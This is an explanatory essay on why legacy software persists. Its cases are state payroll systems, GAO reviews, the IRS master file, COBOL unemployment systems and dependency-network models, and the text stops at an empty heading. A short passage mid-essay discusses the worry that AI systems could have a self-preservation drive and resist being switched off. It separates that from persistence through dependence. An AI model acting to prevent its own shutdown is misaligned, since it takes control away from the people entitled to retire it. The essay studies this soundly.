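# Why old software persists: dependency, lock-in and what they suggest about AI services

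## What is legacy software, and what does it mean to persist without a drive?

Legacy software is software that an organisation still uses and that is costly or risky to change or replace. Governments, banks, insurers and airlines all run some, and parts of it date from the 1970s. Software engineers have worked on the problem since the 1990s, mostly on how to keep such systems running and how to move off them. Legacy software also raises the more general question of how something can become very hard to remove without doing anything to stay.

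### What hangs on a payroll program

California pays its state workforce with programs that date to the late 1970s, according to the California State Controller's Office in *About the Project*. The core calculation in any payroll program is short. The State of Colorado, which is replacing its own old payroll system, writes it as hours times rate, minus deductions. The program must then send a payment file to the bank to credit each employee's account, the contributions to the pension system, and each person's earnings and withholding to the tax system.

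Suppose somebody switches off the payroll program the day before payday. The bank gets no file, so nobody is paid. The pension system has no contributions to record for the month, and the tax system has no earnings figures to check against what employees later declare. All three systems still work, but they don't have the data they need. Each has a dependency on the payroll program, meaning it needs the program to do its own job. The three systems are the program's dependents, and so are the employees waiting for their pay.

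Real payroll systems have many more dependents than three. Colorado's Department of Personnel and Administration, in its *CPPS Interface Inventory*, counted about 157 interfaces with the state's payroll system. (An interface is the part of a system that others use.) Seventeen bring data in and 140 send it out. The list includes the bank and the pension fund, along with less obvious dependents: the unit that passes on child support from employees' wages, a service that sends emergency alerts to staff phones, the state telephone directory, and a vendor that confirms a person's employment when they apply for a loan. Most of these interfaces are crude. In about nine in ten, the payroll system leaves a file on a server and a script carries the records onward. Modern programs more often use an API, which lets one program request data from another, but the department considers that impossible here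 because of how the old system stores its files.

Dependencies can also be indirect. Colorado's payroll system exchanges data every day with the website where employees look up their pay. A separate data warehouse draws on that website's databases for 44 of the 74 reports it provides to state agencies. An analyst who reads one of those reports therefore depends on the payroll program, but may never have heard of it. In *Payroll Modernization* (2023), a briefing for a committee of the state legislature, the Colorado Department of Personnel and Administration warned that a failure of the program would cripple the whole system and directly affect the pay of more than 33,000 people in thirty agencies.

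### Legacy systems, COBOL and mainframes

Both states' payroll programs are legacy systems, meaning they are old, still in use, and costly or risky to change or replace. Researchers word the definition differently. *When Stakeholder-centric Requirements Engineering is Not Enough* (Karper, Tamburri and colleagues, 2026) describes a business-critical system of high economic value that gets harder to maintain as its technology ages, its documentation decays and the people who understand it leave. Complaints about old software tend to leave out its high value.

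People usually associate legacy software with COBOL running on a mainframe, which is what Colorado has. A mainframe is a large computer that big organisations use for bulk work such as censuses, payrolls and bank transactions. COBOL, short for Common Business-Oriented Language, is a programming language first specified in 1960. According to Strategic Finance's *COBOL the Everlasting Software*, it was created because companies could not easily move their business programs from one mainframe to another. Mary Hawes, a planning analyst at a division of the computer maker Burroughs, proposed a common language in March 1959, and a committee from industry and government took up the idea. The designers wanted a language that read like ordinary English, ran on different makers' machines and could handle business calculations such as payroll. An interviewee in Marketplace's *The 65-year-old computer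 system at the heart of American business* argued that organisations with enormous volumes of transactions still need systems built for them, and that COBOL on a mainframe is such a system.

A system doesn't have to be very old or written in an old language to count as legacy, though. In a survey for *Industrial Perception of Legacy Software Systems and Their Modernization* (2014), Batlajery, Khadka and colleagues found practitioners split roughly in half on whether the programming language had anything to do with it. *Challenges in migrating legacy software systems to the cloud* (2020) extends the term to web-based systems on current technology that no longer meet the needs of the business. *Model-Driven Legacy System Modernization at Scale* (Böhm, Schoonbaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a good example, the software a European port company uses to run its terminals. Its developers have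 worked on it only since 2006, mostly in C#, a language still in wide use. Yet it has more than 1,500 web pages, core components that rely on discontinued technology, and a shrinking number of staff who know it well.

### What it costs to leave

The switching cost of a system is whatever its users must spend or risk to move to another. In its 2026 budget request for the *California State Payroll System (CSPS) Project*, the California State Controller's Office gives a total of $1.24 billion for replacing the state's payroll system. The new system will reach more than 165 departments and 300,000 users, at about $4,000 a user. The office expects the first departments to move in May 2028, and the state will have to support both systems from then until the last department has moved.

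The risk is harder to quantify, and Canada's experience suggests that it can be the larger part. The federal government there replaced a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees with a new one, Phoenix, in 2016, according to *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2018). Staff were then underpaid, overpaid or not paid at all. The government is now replacing Phoenix, according to a later report from the same office, *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government's new pay system*.

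Part of the risk is not knowing what the old system does. Karper and colleagues worked with a multinational energy company that wanted to renew the software behind its emissions reports. Its staff largely agreed that the written requirements for the new system were clear and correct, but they disagreed substantially about which of those requirements the old system already met. An organisation in that position cannot confidently say what it would lose by switching.

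Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep users on a system they would not choose if they were starting over. California fits this description fairly well. The state pays many employees before the monthly pay period has ended, and its payroll system cannot account for changes that arrive after the cut-off, so some people are overpaid and have to return the money. The state recovered over $8.5 million in 2025, according to Government Technology's *California Wants to Fix Its Payroll System, but It Won't Be Quick*, a reprint of a 2026 *Sacramento Bee* article. It began an earlier replacement project in 2004 and suspended it in 2013, after a pilot with a small group of workers ran into payroll problems. Russ Nichols, a former deputy chief information officer of the state, told the newspaper that the system is hard to replace because of decades of custom building, 21 bargaining units with separate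 contracts, and personnel rules that no off-the-shelf product could accommodate.

The orderly way to retire an obsolete system is deprecation. In their book on software engineering, engineers at Google use the word for the whole process of moving users off the system and then removing it. Moving the users, data and functions is called migration. Some migrations go well. In April 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that it had replaced a COBOL payroll system after eight months of work with two other agencies. It had to reconstruct decades-old business rules from thin documentation and map what depended on what. Colorado's replacement project, COMPAS, is at an earlier stage. It began user testing in June 2026 with about 180 testers, and set aside the second of three phases for checking that the new system works with the ones connected to it.

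### Three reasons why a thing may persist

Software may persist because of drive, dependence or neglect. Drive means a system's disposition to act so as to keep itself running, and does not imply feelings or wishes. A computer worm has neither, but it shows a crude form of drive when it copies itself to new machines faster than technicians can clean the old ones. Dependence means that other systems and people need the software, as the bank and the pension fund need the payroll program. Neglect means that nobody has got round to removing it.

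One way to tell them apart is to imagine trying to remove the system. A system with a drive to persist would act to prevent its removal, even if it had no users left. If a system persists because of dependence, the obstacle is everything that relies on it, and that obstacle disappears once each dependent has a substitute. When the last of Colorado's 157 interfaces has a new source or is no longer needed, an operator will be able to turn off the old payroll system, which will do nothing to prevent it. If a system persists purely through neglect, nothing stands in the way of removing it, but somebody has to notice it, find a few hours and take responsibility for the decision.

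Legacy software persists through dependence and neglect, without any drive to survive. Engineers often write that old systems "resist" change, and Batlajery and colleagues include the word in their definition, but it is a figure of speech for missing documentation, tangled code and worried dependents. People sometimes do resist. The Google engineers have met colleagues who objected to a removal by saying "I like this code!" In those cases the person, not the program, is acting to keep the program running.

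Operators often set up a program to restart automatically after a crash. This protects the program against faults, but not against an operator who decides to retire it and deletes the restart rule first. Under a literal reading of the definition, the restart might count as a small drive. But a drive is troublesome because it also works against the people entitled to retire the program, and nothing in a payroll system does that.

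Dependence and neglect are distinct ideas, but they overlap in practice. One example is the orphaned service, which keeps running although no person or team owns or maintains it. The Google engineers believe that every organisation of reasonable size has projects like this that people still actively use. They say these commonly arise when the owners build a successor, move to it and leave the old version running, although some critical project still relies on it. The neglect continues because removing the service takes paid staff time, while the cost of leaving it alone is hard to see.

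The California State Controller's Office reports that its payroll staff are fully occupied with supporting the old systems, which leaves them little time to help with the new one. Upkeep of the old systems therefore takes up the people whose knowledge the replacement needs. No part of those systems is directed at that result, though someone who knew only the outcome might suspect them of defending themselves.

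Debate about AI systems that cannot be switched off has centred on a drive to persist. The usual worry is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would adopt similar subgoals, including self-preservation. An AI service, meaning an AI system that performs tasks for others, might also become hard to withdraw in the way that a payroll program does, without having any such subgoal.

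### Old and obsolete

Some old systems persist because they work well. The Google engineers generally favour removing old systems, but they say age alone is not a reason to do so. Their example is LaTeX, a typesetting program that its maintainers have refined over decades and now seldom need to change. Its users depend on it, but they are not locked in if they would choose it again.

Practitioners hold a similar view even of systems they call legacy. Batlajery and colleagues had noticed that academic papers treat legacy systems mainly as a problem, and wanted to know why companies kept them. They interviewed 26 practitioners in the Netherlands, from banks, insurers, government bodies, software firms and elsewhere, and then checked the answers with a survey of 198 people. The practitioners valued the systems for being critical to the business, proven, reliable and fast enough. People who have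 spent careers on such systems may be inclined to think well of them, so the answers need some discounting. But they also complained readily about high maintenance costs and missing expertise, which makes their praise more believable.

The two judgements often apply to the same system. Hawaii's central mainframe has been in service for more than fifty years and handles unemployment benefits, child support and the state payroll. In *ETS Mainframe Modernization Madness* (2026), the Office of the Governor of Hawaiʻi credits it with coping with the surge in demand during the COVID-19 pandemic, but also calls it ageing and increasingly expensive to maintain. Böhm and colleagues point out that organisations often retire systems that no longer have business value before they are old enough to count as legacy. The old programs still running have therefore survived in good part because they are useful.

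## How much decades-old software is still in use, and what does it cost?

Nobody has counted all the old software in use, and most estimates of the total are weak. The evidence is better for one very large user, the US federal government. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, searched for the government's worst legacy systems in 2019 and again in 2025.

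### The federal government's worst cases

For the second review, GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025), auditors asked each of 24 major agencies to name the three legacy systems it most needed to modernise. The agencies named 69 in total. The auditors scored each system on 16 attributes, including its age, its running costs, its exposure to attack, whether its vendor still supported it and whether it used an outdated programming language. The review listed the eleven highest-scoring systems.

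| Agency | Age in years | Outdated language | Unsupported hardware or software | Agency's target date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 60 | Yes | No | No plan |
| Treasury (first system) | 59 | Yes | No | Incomplete |
| Health and Human Services | 55 | Yes | No | Incomplete |
| Treasury (second system) | 51 | Yes | No | Incomplete |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 51 | No | Yes | December 2028 |
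| Agriculture | 41 | Yes | No | 2031 |
| Transportation | 31 | Yes | Yes | 2030 |
| Commerce | 30 | No | Unknown | Incomplete |
| Homeland Security | 30 | No | Yes | September 2026 |
| Energy | 25 | Yes | No | No plan |
| Interior | 23 | Yes | Yes | August 2027 |

Seven of the eleven systems run with known security flaws. The Environmental Protection Agency cannot fix the flaws in its system without modernising it. GAO keeps the systems' names secret to avoid giving attackers a list of targets. In GAO's podcast *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025), Kevin Walsh, the director in charge of the work, described their work only as things like processing taxes, handling biometric data and controlling dams and power plants. He added that eight cannot support "zero trust", a security method that checks users at every step inside a network, not just when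 they enter. Agencies must adopt it by 2033.

The list is good evidence about these eleven systems but weaker evidence about the rest of the government. Agencies chose which systems to put forward and could name at most three each, even if they had more in poor condition. Systems also earned points for age, so older ones were more likely to make the list. GAO thinks there are probably more systems in need of attention.

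Progress since the first review has been slow. In 2019 GAO picked ten systems out of 65, and by February 2025 agencies had finished replacing three of them. According to FedScoop (2025), the three were at the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Defense. Agencies expected to finish four more within a few years and two in five years or more, and had no date for the last. Four of the eleven systems on the 2025 list had also appeared in the 2019 review.

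GAO expects a modernisation plan to contain milestones, a description of the work and an account of what will happen to the old system. Only three of the eleven systems had plans with all three. The last element matters because, as Walsh pointed out, an agency that never switches off the old system ends up maintaining two.

In 2016, GAO recommended that the Office of Management and Budget, the part of the White House that oversees agency spending, tell agencies to identify the systems they need to modernise. The office drafted guidance but never issued it. In 2025, GAO instead suggested that Congress pass a law requiring agencies to write plans for their most critical old systems. As of February 2026, Congress had not acted.

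### What the old systems cost to run

The worst systems account for a small share of the government's spending on information technology. Walsh (2023), in *Agencies Need to Continue Addressing Critical Legacy Systems*, told Congress that the ten systems on the 2019 list together cost about $337 million a year to operate and maintain. That is about a third of one percent of the more than $100 billion the government spends on information technology each year.

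About 80 percent of federal technology spending goes on operating and maintaining existing systems. This often-cited figure doesn't measure what old software costs, because it covers everything already in service, including software that agencies installed last year. A government with no legacy systems would still spend a lot on keeping its computers running.

Much of the cost shows up when something breaks or a replacement is late. In June 2015 a hardware failure in the State Department's old consular systems stopped visa processing for 13 days and left a backlog of 650,000 visas. The Department of Education fell behind on replacing its student aid systems, and running one of the old ones longer than planned was going to cost at least $26.5 million. Old systems also need people with rare skills. The Social Security Administration had to rehire retired employees to maintain its COBOL code.

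### The taxpayer master file

The National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems* takes GAO's 2025 list to include the main taxpayer databases of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. One of these, the Individual Master File, dates from the 1960s and holds every individual taxpayer's account. Several auditors have written about it, which makes it a good case to examine in detail.

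According to an IRS privacy assessment (2026), the master file is a set of batch programs on a mainframe. Transactions pile up during the day, and at night the programs update each account with the new returns, payments and adjustments, then send out data for refunds, notices and reports. Because the updates run overnight, staff cannot get a real-time view of a taxpayer's account. Walsh told Congress that the IRS also needed a newer system to provide more information for fighting fraud and identity theft.

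Many systems depend on the master file, though the public never uses it directly. IRS employees see its data through another system, which is written in COBOL and dates from 1973. More than 60,000 of them use that system every day, according to the IRS's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan*. The master file also supplies data to the programs that look for fraudulent returns, send notices to taxpayers and track liens on property. Outside the IRS, it exchanges data with the Census Bureau, the Social Security Administration, the federal child support office and the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service. The replacement programme depends on it too, because the programme's database reads the master file's data from the same mainframe.

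The IRS set up that programme, the Customer Account Data Engine 2, in 2009. One of its aims is to rewrite the master file in Java, a language that many programmers know. Much of the existing code is in assembly language, in which programmers spell out a processor's instructions almost one by one. In 2016 the IRS started a project to rewrite the two most complex programs, which post transactions to accounts and settle them.

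In January 2023 GAO reported that the IRS had suspended six modernisation initiatives, two of them essential to replacing the master file, and had moved the staff to other projects. The target of finishing by 2030 no longer applied. By April 2023 the IRS had substantial new funding from Congress, and officials said they would finish by fiscal year 2028.

*The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), shows why rewriting two programs took so long. The new engine's output had to match the old system's, so testers compared the two sets of results and investigated the differences. Some were mistakes in the new Java code. Others came from inconsistencies in the old system's data, which were harmless there but prevented the new engine from matching its output. The IRS accepted a third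 group of differences after checking that they would not disrupt any downstream system.

The engine also had to finish its work within three hours, but in October 2023 it was taking 4.6. Engineers solved this by doubling the number of mainframe partitions it ran on.

The IRS planned to run the old and new systems side by side from April 2024, but only after the new one had completed 38 processing cycles without a defect. By autumn 2023 the project team knew it would miss that target, and the chief information officer agreed to start the parallel run anyway and fix defects along the way. Under this plan the new system would have gone live in January 2025 without having run in production during the peak of a tax season, and the IRS would have had to keep the old programs ready in case it failed. The agency eventually decided to wait until after the 2025 filing season, according to Government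 Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024). The IRS had estimated that a six-month delay could cost up to $70 million.

The new engine has been in production since mid-2025. The IRS has also converted several of the programs that prepare transactions for posting, and plans to convert more in 2026 and 2027. It has not started work on the programs that finalise accounts or on a new store for the accounts. Seventeen years after it set up the programme, the IRS has replaced the most complex part of the master file but still runs much of the old code around it. The budget line that covers this work, along with some other tax systems, came to $292 million in fiscal 2025, about two-thirds of which went on development.

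### How many lines of COBOL are there?

Articles about old software often estimate how much COBOL exists worldwide, usually at hundreds of billions of lines. *NJ Needs Programmers who Know 60-year-old Computer Language* (Lomberg, 2020) gives a figure of 220 billion lines in use and credits Reuters.

Another popular figure, from a *Wired* column excerpted in Briefly's *COBOL is the asbestos of programming languages*, is that 300 billion lines of code had been written by the year 2000, 80 percent of them in COBOL. That makes 240 billion lines of COBOL written by then, whereas the 220 billion lines are supposed to be still in use twenty years later. If both figures are right, either organisations retired very little COBOL in those two decades, or programmers wrote new COBOL almost as fast as organisations retired the old. Either is possible, but nobody seems to have checked.

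Counts from single institutions are more reliable, and Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down* (2018) gives two. The Bank of New York Mellon reported 343 million lines of COBOL in active use in 2012, across 112,500 programs, and the Social Security Administration reported about 60 million in 2014. The popular total of 220 billion lines is equivalent to about 640 banks with as much COBOL as the Bank of New York Mellon. That is possible, given how many banks, insurers and government agencies there are, but a total a fifth of the size would fit these two counts just as well.

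The estimates can therefore support the claim that large institutions still run a great deal of COBOL, but they don't show whether the amount is growing or shrinking, or what it costs. Line counts are a poor guide to cost anyway. A COBOL program can be about twice as long as the same program in a more modern language, and a count of COBOL would miss the assembly code at the core of the IRS master file. Colorado's list of 157 payroll interfaces is a better guide to how hard that system is to replace than its line count would be.

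### Unemployment benefits in 2020

The best attempt to estimate the cost of old software comes from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Millions of Americans lost their jobs in March and April 2020 and applied for unemployment benefits, which each state pays through its own computer system. Websites crashed and payments fell months behind. The governor of New Jersey publicly asked for volunteers who knew COBOL.

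All states had once used COBOL for these benefits, but by 2020 only 28 still did. Navarrete (2026), in *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, compared them with the other 22. Michael Navarrete, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, measured daily spending on credit and debit cards in each state, relative to January 2020 and adjusted for the season. The core of his model, in simplified form, is:

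spending = β × (COBOL state, after 13 March 2020) + state effect + day effect + controls

The state effect removes differences between states that stay the same throughout the year, and the day effect removes whatever happens to all states on the same day, such as a change in federal policy. With both removed, β measures how much further spending fell in COBOL states than in the others once the emergency began.

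Spending fell by nearly 30 percent in both groups by the end of March and then recovered more slowly in the COBOL states. Over the rest of 2020 the difference was 2.8 percentage points. By Navarrete's rough calculation, the failure to modernise lowered the country's economic output by at least $40 billion. *Don't Inhale* (Larson, 2026), the *Wired* column mentioned above, quotes a higher rough calculation of $105 billion.

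COBOL states leaned Democratic and their residents were more cautious about the virus, so they might have spent less regardless of the software their governments used. Navarrete controls for infections, deaths and each state's Republican vote share in 2016. Adding controls for poverty, education, the size of the restaurant and hotel trade, and the generosity of benefits makes little difference to the result.

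Even so, 2.8 points looks too large. Navarrete cites an estimate by Ganong and colleagues that the extra $600 a week Congress added to every unemployment payment raised total spending by 2.7 percent. Slow payment in some states is unlikely to have reduced spending by as much as the whole supplement raised it. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, since Navarrete's includes knock-on effects in the local economy and theirs does not. But the measured difference in delays is also modest. The share of claims that took more than 70 days to pay rose by 2.1 percentage points more in COBOL states. Navarrete regards this as a lower bound, because the official data leave out the time people spent trying to file a claim. Unrecorded delays probably explain some of the spending gap, and factors unrelated to software may also explain some of it.

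The study compares states, so it leaves out a cost that fell on all of them alike. Policymakers wanted to raise benefits in proportion to each person's former wage. They knew that many states' old systems would take too long to make that change, according to a congressional adviser who spoke to Navarrete, so Congress chose a flat $600 for everyone. As a result, the median recipient got more from unemployment benefits than from their previous job.

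### Was COBOL to blame?

In *Built to Last* (2020), the historian of technology Mar Hicks argues that COBOL was not to blame for the problems with states' claims systems. COBOL programmers rushed to volunteer, but the states turned out not to need them. In New Jersey, later investigations found that the errors and slowdowns came from the website where people filed their claims, which was written in Java, a much newer language. The COBOL system behind it went on processing claims. Ad Hoc's *The problem might not be COBOL* (2020), a blog post by a government technology contractor, agrees that New Jersey hired no COBOL developers and that the trouble lay in web forms that could not handle the demand. Hicks attributes the underlying problem to states cutting their budgets and laying off the people who used to maintain these systems.

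This is convincing for New Jersey but less so for the country as a whole. Hicks was writing in July 2020, before anyone could compare the states, and drew on interviews with about a dozen programmers. Wisconsin seems to have had a different problem. Programmers had been extending its benefits system for fifty years, and it had about 8.6 million lines of code. In 2020 the system rejected more than 250,000 claims, compared with 50,000 to 100,000 in earlier years. Staff had to work through them by hand, in a unit that grew from 16 people to 140. In June the state was still processing claims from March. A better website would not have fixed that, although complicated new federal programmes caused part of the difficulty and would have done so with any software.

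Hicks and Navarrete disagree less than they seem to. Navarrete accepts that COBOL can do anything a modern language can. He uses it to identify states that had not modernised, which were also more likely to have poor websites and ageing mainframes. A state that had underfunded its system for years would probably appear in his data as a COBOL state with long delays, which is what Hicks would predict. However, Navarrete thinks there were too few COBOL programmers to meet demand, while Hicks says that plenty of younger people know the language and that states had stopped paying for them.

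A state can either replace its old system or pay people to maintain it properly. Comparing COBOL states that had kept their maintenance staff with those that had not could help show which is better, but Navarrete's data do not separate the two groups. The data do show that the old systems worked well in normal times. Before the pandemic, COBOL states had a smaller share of claims delayed beyond 70 days than states that had modernised, so an official looking at those figures in 2019 would have seen little reason to pay for a new system.

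## How does a component gather dependents, and do they protect it from change?

Most programs have few dependents when they are new. The IRS master file has acquired its dependents over about sixty years. Dependents build up partly because users come to rely on behaviour that nobody promised them, and partly because programmers build new components on top of old ones. The evidence is mixed on whether having many dependents keeps a component from changing.

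### Hyrum's law

Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer, spent years changing low-level code that much of the company used, and found that even the simplest change could cause a failure in some distant system. He concluded that if a system has enough users, somebody will rely on each of its observable behaviours, whatever its developers promise in the documentation. His colleague Titus Winters named this Hyrum's law.

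The 2021 blog post *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* gives an example. Programmers often keep data in a hash table, a structure that finds any item quickly but holds the items in no meaningful order. A program that reads all the items gets them in an order set by the table's internal layout. The documentation for Java's hash table warns that this order may change. In practice the order stays the same for years, until a major new version of Java changes it. By then a large company may have thousands of places in its code that work only with the old order.

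Programmers rarely rely on the order of results on purpose. One might write a test that expects three results in the order they happened to arrive, see it pass, and move on. The test is mistaken, but the company can't finish upgrading Java until somebody deals with it.

The maintainers could ask every team to fix its code, but they would have to ask again at the next upgrade. The developers of JUnit, a tool for running tests, had this problem with the order in which tests ran, and they made the old order official. The engineers in the blog post made the order of the hash table random instead. They still had to deal with the existing failures, but after that nobody could rely on the order, because it changed each time the program ran.

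Kennelly (2025), in *Performance Tip of the Week #93*, describes a similar case at Google. Engineers introduced a fast hash function, the routine that decides where each item goes in a hash table, and warned users in a code comment that they meant to improve it from time to time. Users came to depend on its exact results anyway, sometimes in fragile tests and sometimes in production systems that used the results to label stored data. This dependence delayed improvements. The engineers built a random number into the function's successor and have since been able to replace its inner workings completely.

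The word "every" in Hyrum's law is an exaggeration, but less of one as the number of users grows. Suppose one user in a thousand relies on some quirk. With 10 users, there is about a 1 percent chance that at least one does. With 1,000 users the chance is 63 percent, and with 10,000 it is almost certain that at least one does.

In a study of npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, Kong and colleagues found that changed behaviour accounted for 68.1 percent of the breaking changes that package maintainers had marked, according to *Who Broke Me?* (2026). Some of these changes may well have been improvements, since fixing a bug can break a program that relied on it, as noted in *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of the research. The program's owners may not find out straight away, because their own tests are often too weak to catch a change in a library's behaviour,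 according to *Client--Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (2025).

### Indirect dependents

Most dependence in software is indirect. Linux users install software in packages, and many packages need others to work. Pang and Maslov (2013), in *Universal distribution of component frequencies in biological and technological systems*, traced what the Firefox browser needed on Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, and found 153 packages. Firefox's developers chose only some of these. The chosen packages needed the rest, either directly or through other packages.

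Pang and Maslov found 33,473 packages in all of Ubuntu, with 157,667 direct dependencies, or fewer than five each on average. Including indirect dependencies, the total was 2.4 million, or about 73 each. Python packages show a similar pattern. *PyPitfall* (2025) gives an average of 2.6 direct dependencies and 129.6 indirect ones, although this counts a package each time it appears.

The maintainer of a low-level package therefore has many dependents who never chose it, but who can still come to rely on its quirks.

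### Why old components collect the most dependents

The computational biologists Pang and Maslov asked why a few components are nearly universal while most are rare. They noticed this pattern in Linux and in bacterial genes, and proposed a simple model that fits both.

The model starts with a few components and adds one at a time. Each newcomer depends on a few existing components chosen at random, D of them on average. A component that arrives when there are already *s* others therefore has a D/*s* chance of picking any particular one. If it does, the older component gains the newcomer as a dependent, along with everything that will later depend on the newcomer. Adding these up gives an equation for K(t), the total number of direct and indirect dependents of the component that arrived in position t:

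K(t) = 1 + the sum, over all later positions s, of (D/s) × K(s)

The 1 counts the component itself. When the network has grown to N components, the approximate solution is:

K(t) = (N/t)^D

With D = 2 and 10,000 components, the 5,000th to arrive ends up with about 4 dependents, the 1,000th with about 100, and the 100th with about 10,000, which is the entire network. The formula can't hold for earlier components, because nothing can have more dependents than there are components. (It counts a dependent twice if two routes lead to it, which matters little until the numbers get large.) Nearly every component therefore depends on each of about the first 100. In general, the size of this core is N^((D−1)/D), which is the square root of N when D is 2.

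In this model, early components gather more dependents only because they have been available for longer, and each new dependent brings its own future dependents with it. The early components are no better than the later ones, and nobody prefers them.

Programmers don't choose at random. *On the evolution of Linux kernels*, a study of 224 versions of the program at the centre of Linux, found that new links strongly favoured functions that already had many. This would probably concentrate dependents even further. The size of the core also depends heavily on D. Pang and Maslov measured D at 2.4 for Linux, after removing direct links between packages that a longer chain already connected, and rounded it to 2. For 10,000 components, the formula gives a core of about 215 with D at 2.4, but 100 with D at 2. Pang and Maslov admit they have no real explanation for the value of D, beyond a vague idea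 that the easiest way to make a new package is to combine two existing ones.

### Common is not the same as long-lived

To test whether packages with more dependents are more widely used, Pang and Maslov turned to Ubuntu's "popularity contest", in which volunteers let their computers report which packages they have installed. The data covered 2,047,796 computers. The rank correlation between a package's total number of dependents and the number of computers that had it was 0.47. (A value of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.)

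Some correlation between how many dependents a package has and how often it is installed is almost guaranteed, because anyone who installs Firefox also gets the packages it needs. The correlation is limited because a package can have many dependents that hardly anyone installs. When Pang and Maslov adjusted for differences in the dependents' own popularity, the correlation rose to 0.8, though they chose the adjustments to improve the fit.

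These figures measure how common a package is, not how long it lasts. The Brookhaven National Laboratory press release, *Researchers Find Surprising Similarities Between Genetic and Computer Codes*, blurs this distinction by saying the study looked at how often components "survive". A package could be on every computer this year and absent from the next release. The model can't be used to study how long packages last, because it never removes components. For Linux, even the link between age and dependents is partly an assumption. Pang and Maslov could not easily get the dates when packages first appeared, so they used a package's position in the layers of dependencies to stand in for its age.

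Records of successive releases are more useful here. *Evolution in the Debian GNU/Linux software network* (Villegas, Muñoz and Bonachela, 2020) followed another version of Linux through 14 major releases, the first of which had 486 packages. The average package went from 1.5 direct dependencies to about 4.75, and the share of packages that nothing else used fell from about 80 percent as programmers reused more of them. The researchers then simulated damage by removing a random package and everything that depended on it, directly or indirectly. The average share of the system this disabled fell from release to release, despite the added dependencies.

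Pang and Maslov's model gives a similar result. With D = 2, removing a random component disables about 19 percent of a network of 100 components but only about 2 percent of a network of 10,000, though the number disabled rises from about 19 to about 200. Half of the components in the model have fewer than four dependents, so most removals do little damage, while removing one of the core hundred disables nearly everything. If dependents protect components from removal, they protect only a small minority.

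### Generative entrenchment

The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt had already proposed in the 1980s that the number of things downstream of a part affects how easily that part can change. He called his measure generative entrenchment. *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability* (Wimsatt and Schank, 2004) represents each part of a system as a point, with arrows to the parts it affects. A part's entrenchment is the number of other parts one can reach from it by following the arrows. Pang and Maslov's count of direct and indirect dependents applies the same idea to packages.

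Wimsatt and Schank were interested in how embryos develop. Later stages build on earlier ones, so an arbitrary change to an early stage can disrupt much of what follows. In the simplest models, the chance that a change is an improvement falls exponentially with the number of downstream parts, and the chance that it is fatal rises. Evolution should therefore preserve the most entrenched parts.

They tested this by altering a simulation by the biologist Stuart Kauffman. His simulation had a population of 100 networks, each with 20 genes and 20 connections between them. Random mutations rewired the connections, and networks closer to an ideal design left more offspring. After 1,000 generations, the networks had lost about 45 percent of the connections in the ideal design. Kauffman concluded that natural selection could not maintain a large, specific design.

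He had assumed that losing any connection did equal harm. Wimsatt and Schank made the loss more harmful for connections with more genes downstream. Their networks lost about as many connections overall as his, but nearly all the losses were among connections with fewer genes downstream.

A later version used networks of 100 connections, in five groups of 20, and set the harm from losing each connection directly. Depending on the group, losing one reduced a network's fitness by 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 percent of its original value. A network died if its losses reached 100 percent. Over 2,000 generations, the 2 and 3 percent groups declined throughout. The 5 and 6 percent groups dipped at first and then recovered almost completely, and the 4 percent group hovered just below 80 percent.

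The small differences in how much fitness each lost connection removed had large effects because the same loss matters more when less fitness remains. When a network has already lost half its fitness, losing another 5 percent of the original amount removes 10 percent of what is left. Each loss of a less important connection therefore makes it more important to keep the others whose loss would reduce fitness more.

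The simulations show that selection preserves parts whose loss does more harm, even when the difference is small. Wimsatt and Schank assumed, rather than showed, that parts with more dependents do more harm when they change. They also note that their models leave out modular design and spare parts, both of which should reduce entrenchment, and that biologists have found species, including amphibians, in which early development changes fairly often.

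Software also lacks a population of competing versions for selection to act on. A state, for example, has one payroll system. If entrenchment protects old software, it must be because people avoid changes they expect to go wrong, or reverse changes that have gone wrong.

### How likely is a change to break something?

A simple calculation shows why engineers might be so careful. If each of a component's n dependents has a 0.99 chance of still working after a change, independently of the others, the chance that all of them still work is 0.99^n.

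| Dependents | Chance that all still work |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0.007 |

A change that is very safe for any one dependent is almost certain to break something when there are 500 of them. With the 157 interfaces of Colorado's payroll system, the chance that such a change breaks nothing would be about one in five.

The calculation relies heavily on the assumption of independence, which is often wrong. *Who Broke Me?* cites a study in which changes to default settings in Scikit-Learn, a machine learning library, affected 35 percent of the programs the researchers analysed. Dependents often use a component in the same way, so a change tends to affect many of them or none.

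In the extreme case, 99 changes out of 100 affect nobody and the other one breaks every dependent. Each dependent still has a 0.99 chance of surviving any given change, but the chance that all 500 survive is also 0.99, instead of the 0.007 it would be if they failed independently. An average of five dependents break per change in both cases. Independent failures mean that nearly every change breaks a few dependents, and the maintainers might never hear from some of them. If failures are shared, most changes are harmless, and maintainers could catch the bad one by trying it on a handful of dependents first.

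Real software falls in between. Failures that come from ordinary, documented use are likely to be shared, but those that come from relying on undocumented behavior, as Hyrum's law describes, are more scattered, because one user relies on the order of a list and another on the response time. The calculation that assumes independent failures therefore best fits a component with many users who each rely on different quirks.

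Engineers can raise each dependent's 0.99 chance of surviving a change by choosing safer changes, testing them and warning people. If they raise it to 0.9999, the chance that all 500 dependents survive goes up to 0.95. In that case, dependents make change more laborious but don't prevent it.

### The Linux kernel

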